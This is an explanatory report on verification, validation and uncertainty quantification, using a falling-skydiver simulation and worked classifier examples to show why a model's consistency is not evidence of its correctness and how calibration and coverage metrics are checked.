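# Verification and Validation in Uncertainty Quantification: Why a Classifier's Consistency Is Not Its Correctness

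## What do verification and validation mean in computational science?

Verification and validation are two checks on a computational model, a computer program that predicts how some part of the world behaves. Verification measures how accurately the program solves its own equations. Validation compares the program's predictions with true values from the world. Uncertainty quantification, a related task, estimates how far a prediction may be from the true value and where that uncertainty comes from. Engineers use all three in simulations of air flow, structures and climate, where full experiments are expensive or impossible. Machine learning researchers have since borrowed the terms for classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to assign labels. In that field, "verification" often means testing whether a classifier gives the same answer after a small disturbance.

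Most dictionaries give "verification" and "validation" the same meaning, as the NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms* notes. This report takes its technical definitions from the US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), which defines verification as finding out how accurately a program solves the equations of its mathematical model. Verification consists of code verification, which checks whether the program carries out the intended algorithms correctly, and solution verification, which determines how accurate the answer is for the particular outputs someone needs.

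The council took the wording of its definition of validation from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998). Validation determines how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". The council defines uncertainty quantification as accounting for every source of uncertainty in a calculated physical quantity and quantifying how much each contributes. Teachers have a shorter version, in which verification means solving the equations right and validation means solving the right equations. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) repeats it.

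### From a falling body to a program

Suppose someone wants to know how far a skydiver falls in the first 10 seconds after leaving the aircraft. The skydiver, the air and the Earth make up the physical system, which a mathematical model represents with equations. The simplest model leaves out the air. In it, the skydiver starts from rest and accelerates at a constant g = 9.81 m/s², so the distance fallen after T seconds is ½gT², or 490.5 m for T = 10.

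Most engineering models have no exact formula like this, so a program has to approximate the solution. It can divide the 10 seconds into steps of length h and, at each step, add the current speed times h to the distance, then add g times h to the speed. This is Euler's method, and the program that runs it is the computational model. Verification checks how accurately the program solves the equations, and validation checks how closely the model's output matches the skydiver's actual fall.

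The distance after 10 seconds is the quantity of interest, the output the user needs. Both checks have to be made for a specific quantity of interest, because the same model can be good for one output and poor for another. Euler's method gives the skydiver's speed exactly in this model, whatever the step length, because the speed grows by the same amount every second. With one-second steps, though, it puts the distance 49 m too low. The National Research Council gives the example of a structural component whose maximum stress may be much more uncertain than its average stress.

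### Checking the computation

Solution verification here means shortening the time step and checking how the answer changes. With steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 s, the program gives about 441, 466 and 478 m. Euler's method always underestimates the distance because it uses the speed at the start of each step, when the skydiver is slowest. Adding up the steps gives ½gT² − ½gTh, so the answer is too low by about 49 m for each second of step length h. Halving the step halves the error, and the answers converge on 490.5 m.

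The AIAA guide ranks this kind of systematic refinement of the time step and spatial grid as the most important activity in verification testing. It also works when the exact answer is unknown. Because the error halves each time, the last change in the answer (12.3 m) equals the remaining error, so adding it to the last answer, 478.2 m, gives 490.5 m. This is called Richardson extrapolation. Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, applied it to the air temperature in a simulated hypersonic wind tunnel. Grids of 128, 256 and 512 cells gave 85.307, 85.824 and 85.954 kelvin. The second change was about a quarter of the first, as theory predicts for their method, and they extrapolated to an estimate of 85.998 kelvin for the exact solution of the equations.

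Refinement can miss mistakes in the program. If the programmer had typed 9.18 for 9.81, the answers would settle just as smoothly, but on the wrong value of 459 m. Code verification looks for such errors by running the program on problems with known answers. This is why *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* requires students to simulate a projectile without drag before they add drag.

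When the equations have no known solution, testers can manufacture one. They pick a function, say x = t³, substitute it into the equations, and work out what extra force term would make it the exact solution. When run with that term, the program has to reproduce t³. The National Research Council does not count comparing one code with another as verification, partly because often nobody can verify the reference code either. Two programs that both ignore air resistance would agree on 490.5 m despite the omission.

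### Where the remaining error can sit

Roy and Oberkampf trace the uncertainty in a simulation to its inputs, its numerical approximation, and the form of its model, meaning all the assumptions built into its equations. Engineers propagate input uncertainty by running the model many times over the plausible range of its inputs and recording the spread of the results. They use verification to address the uncertainty from numerical approximation and validation to address the uncertainty from model form.

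Propagating the uncertainty is simple in the skydiver's case because the distance is proportional to g. Varying g by 0.1% changes the distance by 0.1%, or about 0.5 m. An analyst who stopped there would report 490.5 ± 0.5 m, using a program whose solution had been verified.

A real skydiver falls about 345 m. Air resistance grows with speed until it balances the skydiver's weight, after which the speed stays nearly constant at around 55 m/s. If resistance is proportional to the square of speed, the distance fallen is (V²/g) × ln cosh(gT/V), where V is the terminal speed. LeeH (2010) gives this formula on a University of Illinois physics page, and with V = 55 m/s it yields 345 m. This figure is also calculated, and stands in for the measurement that a proper validation would need. The drag-free model overestimates the distance by about 146 m, roughly 300 times the uncertainty that came from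 gravity. The model therefore fails validation for almost any use involving a skydiver.

The 146 m difference is model-form error, which comes from the model itself being wrong and remains even when its inputs and arithmetic are exact. Neither of the earlier tests could have exposed it, because both compare the model with itself. Refinement compares two runs of the drag-free program, one with a shorter step, and varying gravity compares runs with slightly different values of g. None of these runs includes air resistance. Terminal speed is not an input to the model, so varying the inputs cannot reveal its effect. Getting down to 345 m by changing gravity alone would require cutting g by 30%.

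In this example, refining the time step moves the answer away from the truth. A crude step of 2.5 s gives 368 m, only 23 m from the skydiver's actual fall, because the undercount in Euler's method happens to offset the error from ignoring air resistance. This is one reason engineers verify before they validate. The National Research Council warns that numerical error can make it difficult to tell whether a program is getting the "right answer for the right reason".

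In their wind-tunnel example, Roy and Oberkampf put the numerical uncertainty on their coarsest grid at 0.86 kelvin and the model-form uncertainty at 3.27 kelvin, though they invented the "experimental" data for illustration. They also report that in limited testing of their method, model form was a dominant contributor to the total uncertainty, even for relatively accurate models. This is thin evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that the problem is not limited to toy models like the skydiver.

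### Why fitting parameters is not validation

The obvious way to fix a 146 m miss is to adjust the model until it matches. Engineers call this calibration, but we call it parameter fitting here because "calibration" has another meaning for classifiers. Setting g to 6.90 m/s² makes the drag-free model give exactly 345 m at 10 seconds. The table shows how the fitted model does at other times.

| Time since exit | Distance with air resistance | Drag-free model, g = 9.81 | Drag-free model, fitted g = 6.90 |
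|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 3.4 m |
| 5 s | 109 m | 123 m | 86 m |
| 10 s | 345 m | 490.5 m | 345 m |
| 20 s | 887 m | 1,962 m | 1,379 m |

The fitted model matches exactly at 10 seconds, the one point used to set its parameter. It is worse than the original at 1 and 5 seconds, is still off by nearly 500 m at 20 seconds, and has a false value for gravity. The match at 10 seconds is no evidence for the model, because the fitting guaranteed it. King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that one can often fit a flexible model to a dataset even when its structure is wrong, so validation needs data that was not used in the fitting. The National Research Council recommends holdout tests, in which analysts withhold some measurements, predict them, and then compare the predictions with the measurements.

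Measurements of real falling balls show the same absorption of error. Soleimani, Barbillon and colleagues (2026), in *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation*, fitted a drag-free model to camera recordings of a dropped basketball, holding gravity at 9.8 m/s² and estimating the release height. They added a correction term for whatever the model left out. When the correction could act over the whole fall, the estimated height was near 49 m, which was too high, and the correction offset the excess by lowering the early part of the path. When they allowed the correction only where it exceeded a threshold, the estimate dropped to about 46.6 m, close to the nominal height. The drag-free model then accounted for the early part of the fall, and the correction began at about the 16th to 18th measurement, as drag built up.

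Roy and Oberkampf object to the common practice of fitting a model's parameters to hide its mismatch with experiments. They would rather add the mismatch to the prediction's stated uncertainty. The resulting interval is wider, but it reflects what the experiments found.

### Tested and untested conditions

Even a fair comparison with new measurements tests a model only under the conditions of those measurements. In the first second of the fall, air resistance reduces the distance the skydiver falls by less than 3 cm. If the tests covered only that second, and the intended use tolerated an error of 10 cm, the drag-free model would rightly pass. Nine seconds later, the same model is off by 146 m. *Discovery of Physics from Data* (2019), which supplied the recordings of falling balls, explains that a ball with drag starts out as if in free fall and only gradually tends towards constant speed.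 Tests confined to the early phase can therefore barely detect the force that dominates later.

The National Research Council works through a similar case with a bowling ball. Analysts time drops from heights of 10 to 50 m, use them to narrow down an uncertain value of g, and predict the time for a drop from 60 m, which agrees well with the measurement. They also want to predict the time from 100 m, but their tower is only 60 m high. The extrapolation is plausible because air resistance has little effect on a heavy bowling ball at these speeds, but the council concedes that confidence in it is hard to quantify formally. Applying the model to a different ball is riskier, since the gravity-only model fitted to the bowling ball does not accurately predict the drop times of a basketball or a baseball.

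A validation study must also allow for errors in the measurements. Random timing errors average out over repeated drops, but a stopwatch that runs slow shortens every measured time, and repeating the drop with the same watch will not reveal this error.

The AIAA guide reserves the word "prediction" for the use of a model under conditions in which nobody has validated it. According to the guide, verification and validation are records of past performance on specified problems and don't directly establish the accuracy of such predictions. One can still estimate how the error might grow. Roy and Oberkampf measured the mismatch between their wind-tunnel model and the invented data at pressures of 7, 10 and 12 megapascals, fitted a line through the three values, and extended it to the pressure of interest, 20 megapascals, adding a margin for the extrapolation. This estimate assumes that the mismatch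 keeps following the line. For the skydiver, a line drawn through the errors of the first two seconds would fall far short of 146 m.

A model is not necessarily reliable for every case that lies between tested ones. With one variable, such as drop height, it is clear which cases those are. With dozens of variables, however, a finite set of measurements covers so little of the possible conditions that, as the National Research Council observes, virtually any new problem lies outside the region they enclose. The council therefore rejects the bare statement that a model is "validated". A justified statement specifies the quantity of interest, the accuracy and the range of conditions for which it holds, for instance that the drag-free model gives a skydiver's distance to within 10 cm during the first second of the fall.

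## How does the distinction carry over to a learned classifier?

Unlike the skydiver program, which started from equations that someone had written down, a learned classifier starts from examples. To build one that recognises animals in photographs, developers collect images that people have labelled "cat", "dog" and so on, and choose a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The formula turns an image's pixel values into a score for each label, and the label with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Training begins with random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The random seed sets the starting weights and usually the order of the examples, so two training runs on the same images can produce different classifiers.

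Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, describe the change from engineering models to machine learning as a move from deduction to induction. Engineers derive their equations from physical principles such as conservation laws, whereas machine learning extracts relationships from data, and these need not be causal. This leaves verification without an exact solution like that of the drag-free equations, against which an analyst could measure the program's error. Apart from rounding, a computer that applies a trained classifier's weights to the pixels gets exactly the output that the formula defines. The only candidates for the "exact" answer for a photograph are the classifier's own output, which it matches trivially, and the true label, and comparing the output with the true label is validation.

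Training a classifier is a mathematical problem, because it means searching for the weights with the lowest loss. Training often stops before it finds them, and Jakeman and colleagues count the shortfall as a separate source of uncertainty. But even the best possible weights for the training images can give wrong answers on new ones. Also, nobody can say in advance what the weights should be. According to *A Unified Framework for Structured Flow Modeling* (2026), learned parameters are not subject to explicit requirements, so one can assess their correctness only statistically.

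Software engineers define verification more broadly, as checking a design and its implementation against specified requirements. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applies this definition to neural networks. But the main requirement is that the classifier should call cats "cat", and developers train classifiers because they cannot write that down as a rule about pixels. They can only give examples of it, and checking a classifier against labelled examples is again validation.

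Researchers still use the word "verification" for learned models. It can mean testing a model on artificial problems with known answers, proving that it has some stated property, or checking that it gives the same output after a disturbance.

### Artificial problems with known answers

Known-answer tests stay closest to the original meaning. Jakeman and colleagues make 16 recommendations for learned models of physical systems, such as a network that predicts a glacier's speed from its thickness and the friction beneath it. The recommendations cover problem definition, verification, validation, and what they call continuous credibility building, which includes documenting the data and comparing the model with alternatives. Jakeman and colleagues did not write the recommendations for image classifiers, but much of the advice on verification would apply.

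For code verification, they suggest generating artificial data from a model with randomly chosen parameters, training on that data, and comparing the recovered parameters or predictions with the true ones. As with the manufactured solution x = t³, the tester knows the right answer by construction.

The result is harder to interpret than it was for the skydiver, where halving the time step had to halve the error and any other ratio would have pointed to a mistake. For most neural networks, no one knows how fast the error should fall. Jakeman and colleagues add that there is no general procedure for refining a network, for example by widening it as the data grow, and that the error often levels off because training has settled on weights that small steps can't improve. If a network's error stops falling, the cause may be a bug or just the usual difficulty of training.

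They also recommend retraining with different random seeds and different samples of training data to see how much the model's *error* varies. They measure that error on independent data, so two retrained models that made the same mistakes would both score poorly, even though they were consistent with each other.

For solution verification, they recommend repeating these tests on realistic benchmarks. They consider the current practice of scoring one trained model on held-out data insufficient, because it does not show how the error depends on the amount of data or the model's complexity. For validation, the modellers in their glacier example fit the model to surface velocities and then test whether it predicts the movement of the grounding line, where the ice begins to float.

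*A Unified Framework for Structured Flow Modeling* recommends a similar order of work. "Structural verification" checks the equations and code, and "behavioral verification" then checks whether a model trained on data from a well-understood system, such as a simulated water network, recovers that system's known features. The paper concludes that if a model passes both and then fails on real data, the most likely cause is the data. That follows only if the model's mathematical form suits the real system, which the paper assumes at the outset. The drag-free model, for example, did not fail because of its data.

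Some tests that change the input also count as verification in the original sense. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, examined a program that reads handwritten digits from 64-pixel images. In its simplest version, the program compares two images by multiplying their corresponding pixel values and adding up the products. If a tester shuffles the pixels of every training and test image in the same way and retrains, each sum contains the same products in a different order. The answers and scores cannot change, so a difference of more than a millionth means the code has a bug. The researchers planted bugs in this program and in a neural network, and their tests caught 71% of the bugs.

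The algorithm's mathematics guarantees the expected result here, whatever the images show. A bug-free program that mistook a 7 for a 1 before the shuffle must make the same mistake afterwards. Dwarakanath and colleagues therefore use "validation" only for checking whether the outputs meet a person's expectations.

### Proofs of a stated property

In formal verification, researchers try to prove that a network has some property for every input in a given set. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that for classifiers the property is often label preservation, meaning that h(z) = h(x) for every z in the set, where h(x) is the label the classifier gives to input x. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) instead starts from an input that the classifier already labels correctly and requires h(z) = y, where y is the true label.

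The two conditions are identical when h(x) = y. When the classifier is wrong about x, the first can still hold, and the proof then establishes that the wrong label is stable. The second condition excludes such inputs, but applying it requires knowing the true label.

### Repeating the model's own answer

The remaining kind of verification measures how often a model gives the same answer after the tester brightens the image, adds noise to the weights, retrains with a new seed or rewords the prompt. It requires neither a known answer nor a proof. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* lists two checks of this kind among its "verification-type checks", rerunning code with a fresh seed and asking an AI agent the same question again. It rates the repeated question as the weakest form of independent check, because two runs of one model share its systematic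 biases.

This departs from the original meaning, in which varying a model's inputs is part of uncertainty quantification. The National Research Council considers such runs worth doing "whether or not the computational model is an adequate representation of reality", so a small spread in their results cannot show that the model is adequate.

Refining the time step also compares a program with itself, but it belongs to verification because numerical theory guarantees that a correctly coded method approaches the exact solution as the step shrinks. No such theorem exists for a classifier, so as a tester tries more seeds or brightness settings, its answers may settle on the wrong label, such as "wolf" for a photograph of a husky.

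Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, use "construct drift" to mean computing uncertainty about one thing and citing it to support claims about another. One of their examples is researchers' use of the variance of a model's outputs as a proxy for its epistemic uncertainty. Citing a classifier's stability as evidence that it is correct, without further argument, is the same kind of mistake.

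### Two averages with different references

Suppose a tester has n images. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer to image x, f′(x) its answer after the disturbance, and y the reference label, the value that the tester treats as true. Then:

- accuracy is the share of the n images for which f(x) = y
- consistency is the share of the n images for which f(x) = f′(x)

Accuracy and consistency are both averages of ones and zeros over the same images, and they differ only in what the tester compares f(x) with. Measuring accuracy requires labels, so when labels are expensive, testers often measure consistency, which requires only a second run. Psychologists draw a related distinction between the reliability of a test and its validity.

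A consistency figure means little unless the tester also states how the inputs were disturbed and how matches were counted. A small enough disturbance will leave almost any classifier 100% consistent. If a classifier has an independent 99% chance of keeping its answer on each of ten disturbed copies of an image, a tester who averages over the copies will report 99% consistency, while one who requires all ten to match will report about 90%.

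*Wisdom of the Ensemble* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) defines a model's consistency as its ability to reproduce an output after retraining, "irrespective of whether the outputs are correct/incorrect". The paper is concerned with deployed systems, such as one in a car that detects a distracted driver one day but misses the same behaviour the next, after retraining overnight. It also defines correct-consistency, the share of inputs that the versions before and after retraining both get right. This share cannot exceed the lower of the two accuracies and must be at least their sum minus 100%. If each version is 87% accurate, both may be right on 74% to 87% of inputs.

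Researchers face the same choice of reference when they compare many models on a single image. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), the "consistency score" is expected accuracy, while the "consensus-consistency score" is the fraction of models that predict the group's most common answer. If seven of ten models label a husky "wolf" and three label it "husky", the consensus-consistency score is 0.7 and the consistency score is 0.3.

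### One thousand images

The invented numbers below show how far the two averages can diverge. A tester runs a classifier on 1,000 labelled images, disturbs each image once, and calls an answer stable if it stays the same. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the answer before the disturbance. The last column gives results for the same classifier after developers retrain it to resist such disturbances.

| | First version | After retraining |
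|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 820 | 840 |
| Stable and wrong | 100 | 150 |
| Changed, first answer right | 50 | 5 |
| Changed, first answer wrong | 30 | 5 |
| **Consistency** | 92% | 99% |
| **Accuracy** | 87% | 84.5% |
| Share of stable answers that are wrong | 10.9% | 15.2% |
| Share of errors that are stable | 77% | 97% |

In the first version, 920 of the 1,000 answers are stable, so consistency is 92%. Of the stable answers, 820 are right, as are 50 of the unstable ones, so accuracy is 87%. The other 100 stable answers are consistent errors. They make up 10.9% of the stable answers and 77% of the classifier's 130 mistakes.

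The check is still useful because an unstable answer is more than three times as likely to be wrong as a stable one. Of the 80 answers that changed, 30 (37.5%) were wrong to begin with. A reviewer with time for only 80 images should look at those 80. But correcting all 30 errors would raise accuracy only to 90%, and the reviewer would miss the other 100 errors.

Retraining cuts the number of unstable answers from 80 to 10, and consistency rises to 99%. But the number of mistakes rises from 130 to 155, so accuracy falls to 84.5%. This can happen when training penalises the classifier for changing its answer, because a stable answer avoids the penalty whether it is right or wrong. The consistency check now catches only 5 of the 155 mistakes.

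The retrained version is not necessarily worse in use. On the disturbed images, it gets between 840 and 845 right, while the first version gets between 820 and 850, depending on how many of its 30 unstable errors become correct answers. If users' photographs look more like the disturbed images, retraining may have helped, but finding out requires labels for those images too.

Averaging several models has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues proved that retraining an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task, changes its averaged prediction no more than it changes the members' predictions on average. This is because the change in an average is the average of the individual changes, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel. The proof does not involve the true label, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adding members in this way cannot guarantee more consistency in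 *correct* predictions.

### The constant classifier

A perfectly consistent classifier can have any accuracy. For example, a classifier that answers "cat" to every image is 100% consistent, because no disturbance of the image can change its answer. Its accuracy is the share of test images that show cats, which is 10% if cats are one of ten equally common animals and zero if there are no cats.

Some published measures of consistency give a perfect score to a system that always fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. They ran each task five times and scored its outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does one that fails every time, while three successes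 in five give a score of 0.04. Because the formula counts only success and failure, an agent that fails in five different ways also scores 1. The researchers chose to score repeated failure as consistent because they wanted a measure independent of accuracy. Across 15 models, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, although calibration and robustness generally improved with size.

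A tester can expose a constant classifier by changing the input in ways that should change the answer. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* pairs edits that preserve the right answer to a problem, such as adding a redundant clause, with edits that should change it, such as reversing a comparison. A model that ignores the altered condition and repeats a memorised result passes the first kind of test and fails the second. For images, the tester could replace a cat with a dog.

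These paired tests require some knowledge of the truth, because someone has to know which edits change the right answer, but they do not measure accuracy. A classifier that calls every cat "dog" and every dog "cat" changes its answer exactly when it should, even though it is always wrong.

### Other meanings of the same words

Weather forecasters use "verification" for comparing forecasts with the weather that followed, which the National Research Council would call validation. The World Meteorological Organization's guide *Public Weather Services (PWS)* defines forecast accuracy by this comparison. Forecasters also have their own meaning for "consistency". The web page *Forecast verification* describes a scheme by the meteorologist Allan Murphy in which a forecast is consistent if it matches the forecaster's own best judgement, and its quality depends on how well it matches what happened.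 A forecaster who privately expects rain and forecasts rain is consistent even if the day stays dry.

In work on language models, a "verifier" is usually a program or a second model that judges whether an answer is correct. That job is closer to validation, though the verifier's judgement may be wrong. In formal verification, a verifier is a program that tries to prove properties of a network. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) applies code verification, in the original sense, to these programs. It builds test cases whose correct verdicts are known in advance, and these exposed numerical tolerance problems and an implementation bug in popular verifiers.

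"Consistency" can also refer to a comparison with true values. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (Pernot, 2023) uses the word for a form of calibration, the agreement between a model's stated uncertainty and its actual errors. Testing for it requires reference values, which are needed to calculate each prediction's error. Pernot divides that error by the prediction's stated uncertainty, squares the result, and requires the average to be close to 1 at every level of stated uncertainty. For example, predictions with a stated uncertainty of 0.02 electronvolts should have a typical error of about 0.02 electronvolts.

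*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) discusses "contrast set consistency", which requires a model to correctly answer every question in a bundle of nearly identical ones. The constant classifier would fail every bundle in which the correct answers differ.

"Validation" has another meaning in machine learning. Developers often set aside a "validation set" of labelled examples and use it to choose between versions of a model. The chosen version's score on those examples partly reflects that choice, much as the drag-free model's match at 10 seconds was a result of fitting g. Jakeman and colleagues likewise distinguish validation from cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly hold back part of their data to estimate accuracy on cases like those in the training data.

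## How are a classifier's predictions and confidence checked against true values?

To validate a classifier, testers compare its answers with reference labels on cases like those it will be used on. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, asks modellers to state a model's purpose, performance criteria and context before validating it, and considers missing criteria the most common problem with ecological and environmental models. For an animal classifier, the purpose might be a wildlife survey, the criterion 85% accuracy, and the context daylight photographs from one national park's cameras.

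The testers then draw photographs at random from those cameras, have people label them, run the classifier on them, and score its answers against the labels. These photographs must not have influenced the training or the choice between versions. Each of the usual scores misses some kinds of error, so a poor classifier can do well on any one of them.

### Accuracy and its margin of error

A classifier that gets 870 of 1,000 images right has an accuracy of 87%, but another random draw of 1,000 images would give a slightly different figure. If the images are independent, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.87 × 0.13/1,000), or about 1.06 percentage points. About 95% of draws give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the tester can report 87% plus or minus about 2 points.

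Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) calculate 95% confidence intervals for a classifier with 95% accuracy. They use Wilson's formula, which is more reliable than the simple one for small samples. The interval runs from 83.5% to 98.6% when 38 of 40 answers are right, and from 94.3% to 95.6% when 3,800 of 4,000 are right. A margin of 1 point requires 1,840 cases.

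The simple formula fails when a classifier makes no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the true error rate were e, the chance of no errors in 300 independent cases would be (1 − e)³⁰⁰. For e = 1% this is 4.9%, so 300 cases without an error rule out error rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, the bound is roughly 3/n for n cases without an error, so showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such cases.

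All of this assumes independent cases, and ten photographs of the same fox are not independent. Baygin and colleagues construct an example with 700 recordings from 10 people, of which a classifier gets 85.7% right. Treating the recordings as independent gives an interval of 82.9% to 88.1% for its accuracy. Resampling people rather than recordings, which is the correct method here, gives 67.7% to 91.6%.

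Accuracy also doesn't reflect which cases the classifier gets wrong. In another example from the same tutorial, 100 of 10,000 cases are positive. A rule that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate, while a screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives and raises 495 false alarms is 94.9% accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, is higher for the model (87.5%) than for the constant rule (50%).

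### Stated confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, such as 85% for "wolf". A single answer is either right or wrong, so testing the confidence requires many answers. Lane (2025) explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that if ten answers each have a confidence of 70% and seven are right, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on them.

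Suppose that the classifier with 87% accuracy states only two levels of confidence. It is 95% confident about 600 images, of which it gets 570 (95%) right, and 85% confident about the other 400, of which it gets 300 (75%) right. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the tester groups the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

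ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |a_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, a_b is their accuracy and c_b is their mean confidence. The example gives 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.85| = 0.04, so the stated confidence differs from the accuracy by 4 percentage points on average.

The Brier score is the average of (c − o)², where c is an answer's confidence and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and the example scores 0.1075. When all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, the score splits exactly into two sums:

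Brier = Σ (n_b/n)(c_b − a_b)² + Σ (n_b/n) a_b(1 − a_b)

The first sum, 0.004 here, is the penalty for misstated confidence. The second sum, 0.1035, would remain even if every stated confidence were correct. This second sum is small when the classifier is nearly always right or when its confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidences. When used to check confidence, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The example has 870 × 130 = 113,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 57,000 pairs and the two tie in 47,100, so the AUROC is (57,000 + 47,100/2)/113,100 = 0.71. Perfect separation would give 1, and chance would give 0.5.

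The table shows what happens to these scores when the same 1,000 answers come with different confidences.

| Confidence stated for the 600 and the 400 images | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 0.04 | 0.1075 | 0.71 |
| 95% and 75% | 0 | 0.1035 | 0.71 |
| 60% and 50% | 0.31 | 0.2020 | 0.71 |
| 87% for every image | 0 | 0.1131 | 0.50 |

The last row has a perfect ECE, but its confidences are useless for deciding which answers to double-check. Similarly, a weather forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be dry. AUROC reveals this problem but not the one in the third row, where the ranking is as good as before and the stated confidences are far too low. Likewise, when Baygin and colleagues rescaled the predicted probabilities for 5,000 simulated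 cases, accuracy stayed at 76.9% and AUROC, which in their study measures how well positive cases are ranked above negative ones, stayed at 0.825, while ECE was 0.106, 0.013 or 0.094 depending on the scale.

ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. In the version with an ECE of 0.013, the probabilities were correct by construction, yet going from 10 to 20 bins raised it to 0.019. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If the classifier is 95% confident about equal numbers of cats and foxes, and gets 100% of the cats and 90% of the foxes right, the bin looks perfectly calibrated. The usual version of ECE checks only the confidence in the top label. Lane points out that the probabilities of less likely outcomes can matter when those outcomes are dangerous.

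Both kinds of fault worsen the Brier score, but a single number cannot show which one is present. The score can also make uninformative forecasts of rare events look good. If 1% of people have a disease, giving everyone a 1% chance of having it scores 0.0099, close to the perfect score of 0.

Numerical predictions have the same problem. In *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, Pernot (2023) replaced all the uncertainties in an artificial dataset with a single constant, and the dataset still passed the test of average calibration. In the paper cited earlier for its test of squared errors, Pernot examined a network's predicted energies for 13,885 molecules. The squared ratio of error to stated uncertainty averaged 0.96, close to the ideal of 1, but the uncertainties tended to be too large for light molecules and slightly too small for heavy ones. No finite test set can establish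 calibration for each individual case, so testers have to choose which groups to check.

### Sets of labels with a promised coverage

A classifier can also output a set of labels, such as "wolf or husky", that should contain the true label in, say, 90% of cases. Conformal prediction builds such sets from any classifier. The developer takes 999 labelled images not used in training and scores each image as 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true label. The 900th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

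If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, the score of its true label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of ranking 900th or lower, in which case the set includes the true label. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) contrasts this guarantee, which holds for finite samples under minimal assumptions, with methods such as ensembles that rely more on empirical checks. The guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, though its sets will be larger.

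To check the promise, testers calculate coverage, the share of test cases whose set contains the reference label. Sets that list all possible labels have 100% coverage but carry no information, so testers should also report the average set size.

Coverage is also an average, so it can be high overall but low for one group. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) compares methods on tissue images, 90% of them from one hospital and 10% from another. All the methods reached 90% coverage overall, but with that mix, 95% coverage at the first hospital and 45% at the second would also average 90%.

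### Testing an uncertainty score with ordinary labels

Besides using stated confidence as an uncertainty score, developers compute scores from the disagreement within an ensemble or the spread of answers under perturbation. Ideally, testers would compare each image's score with φ(x), the probability that the classifier is wrong on an input like x, but no dataset contains φ(x). A test set usually has one label per image, which shows only whether the classifier's answer for that image was right.

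*Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (Pignet, Regniez and Klein, 2025) proves that ordinary labels are enough to test the ranking. The paper studies UQ-AUC, which applies the AUROC described above to uncertainty. UQ-AUC is the probability that a right answer has a lower uncertainty score than a wrong one. A score reaches the highest possible UQ-AUC if and only if it ranks inputs in the order of φ(x).

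For example, suppose the classifier has a 40% chance of being wrong about one image and a 10% chance of being wrong about another. The pair affects the metric only when exactly one of the answers is wrong. The probability that only the first answer is wrong is 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, and the probability that only the second is wrong is 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. A score that rates the first image as more uncertain therefore ranks the pair correctly six times as often as incorrectly. In general, if the chances of being wrong about the two images are φ₁ and φ₂, the first probability exceeds the second by φ₁(1 − φ₂) − φ₂(1 − φ₁) = φ₁ − φ₂, so it is always better to rank the image with the larger φ as more uncertain.

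The proof covers only classifiers with two labels and assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data. The metric extends to more labels by comparing each label with all the rest. The proof concerns only how the uncertainty scores rank the cases. Doubling every score leaves UQ-AUC unchanged, so calibration needs a separate check. The proof also does not show that the best possible value is 1. If every image had the same 13% chance of error, no score could beat 0.5, so a low value can mean either that the score is poor or that the errors are unpredictable.

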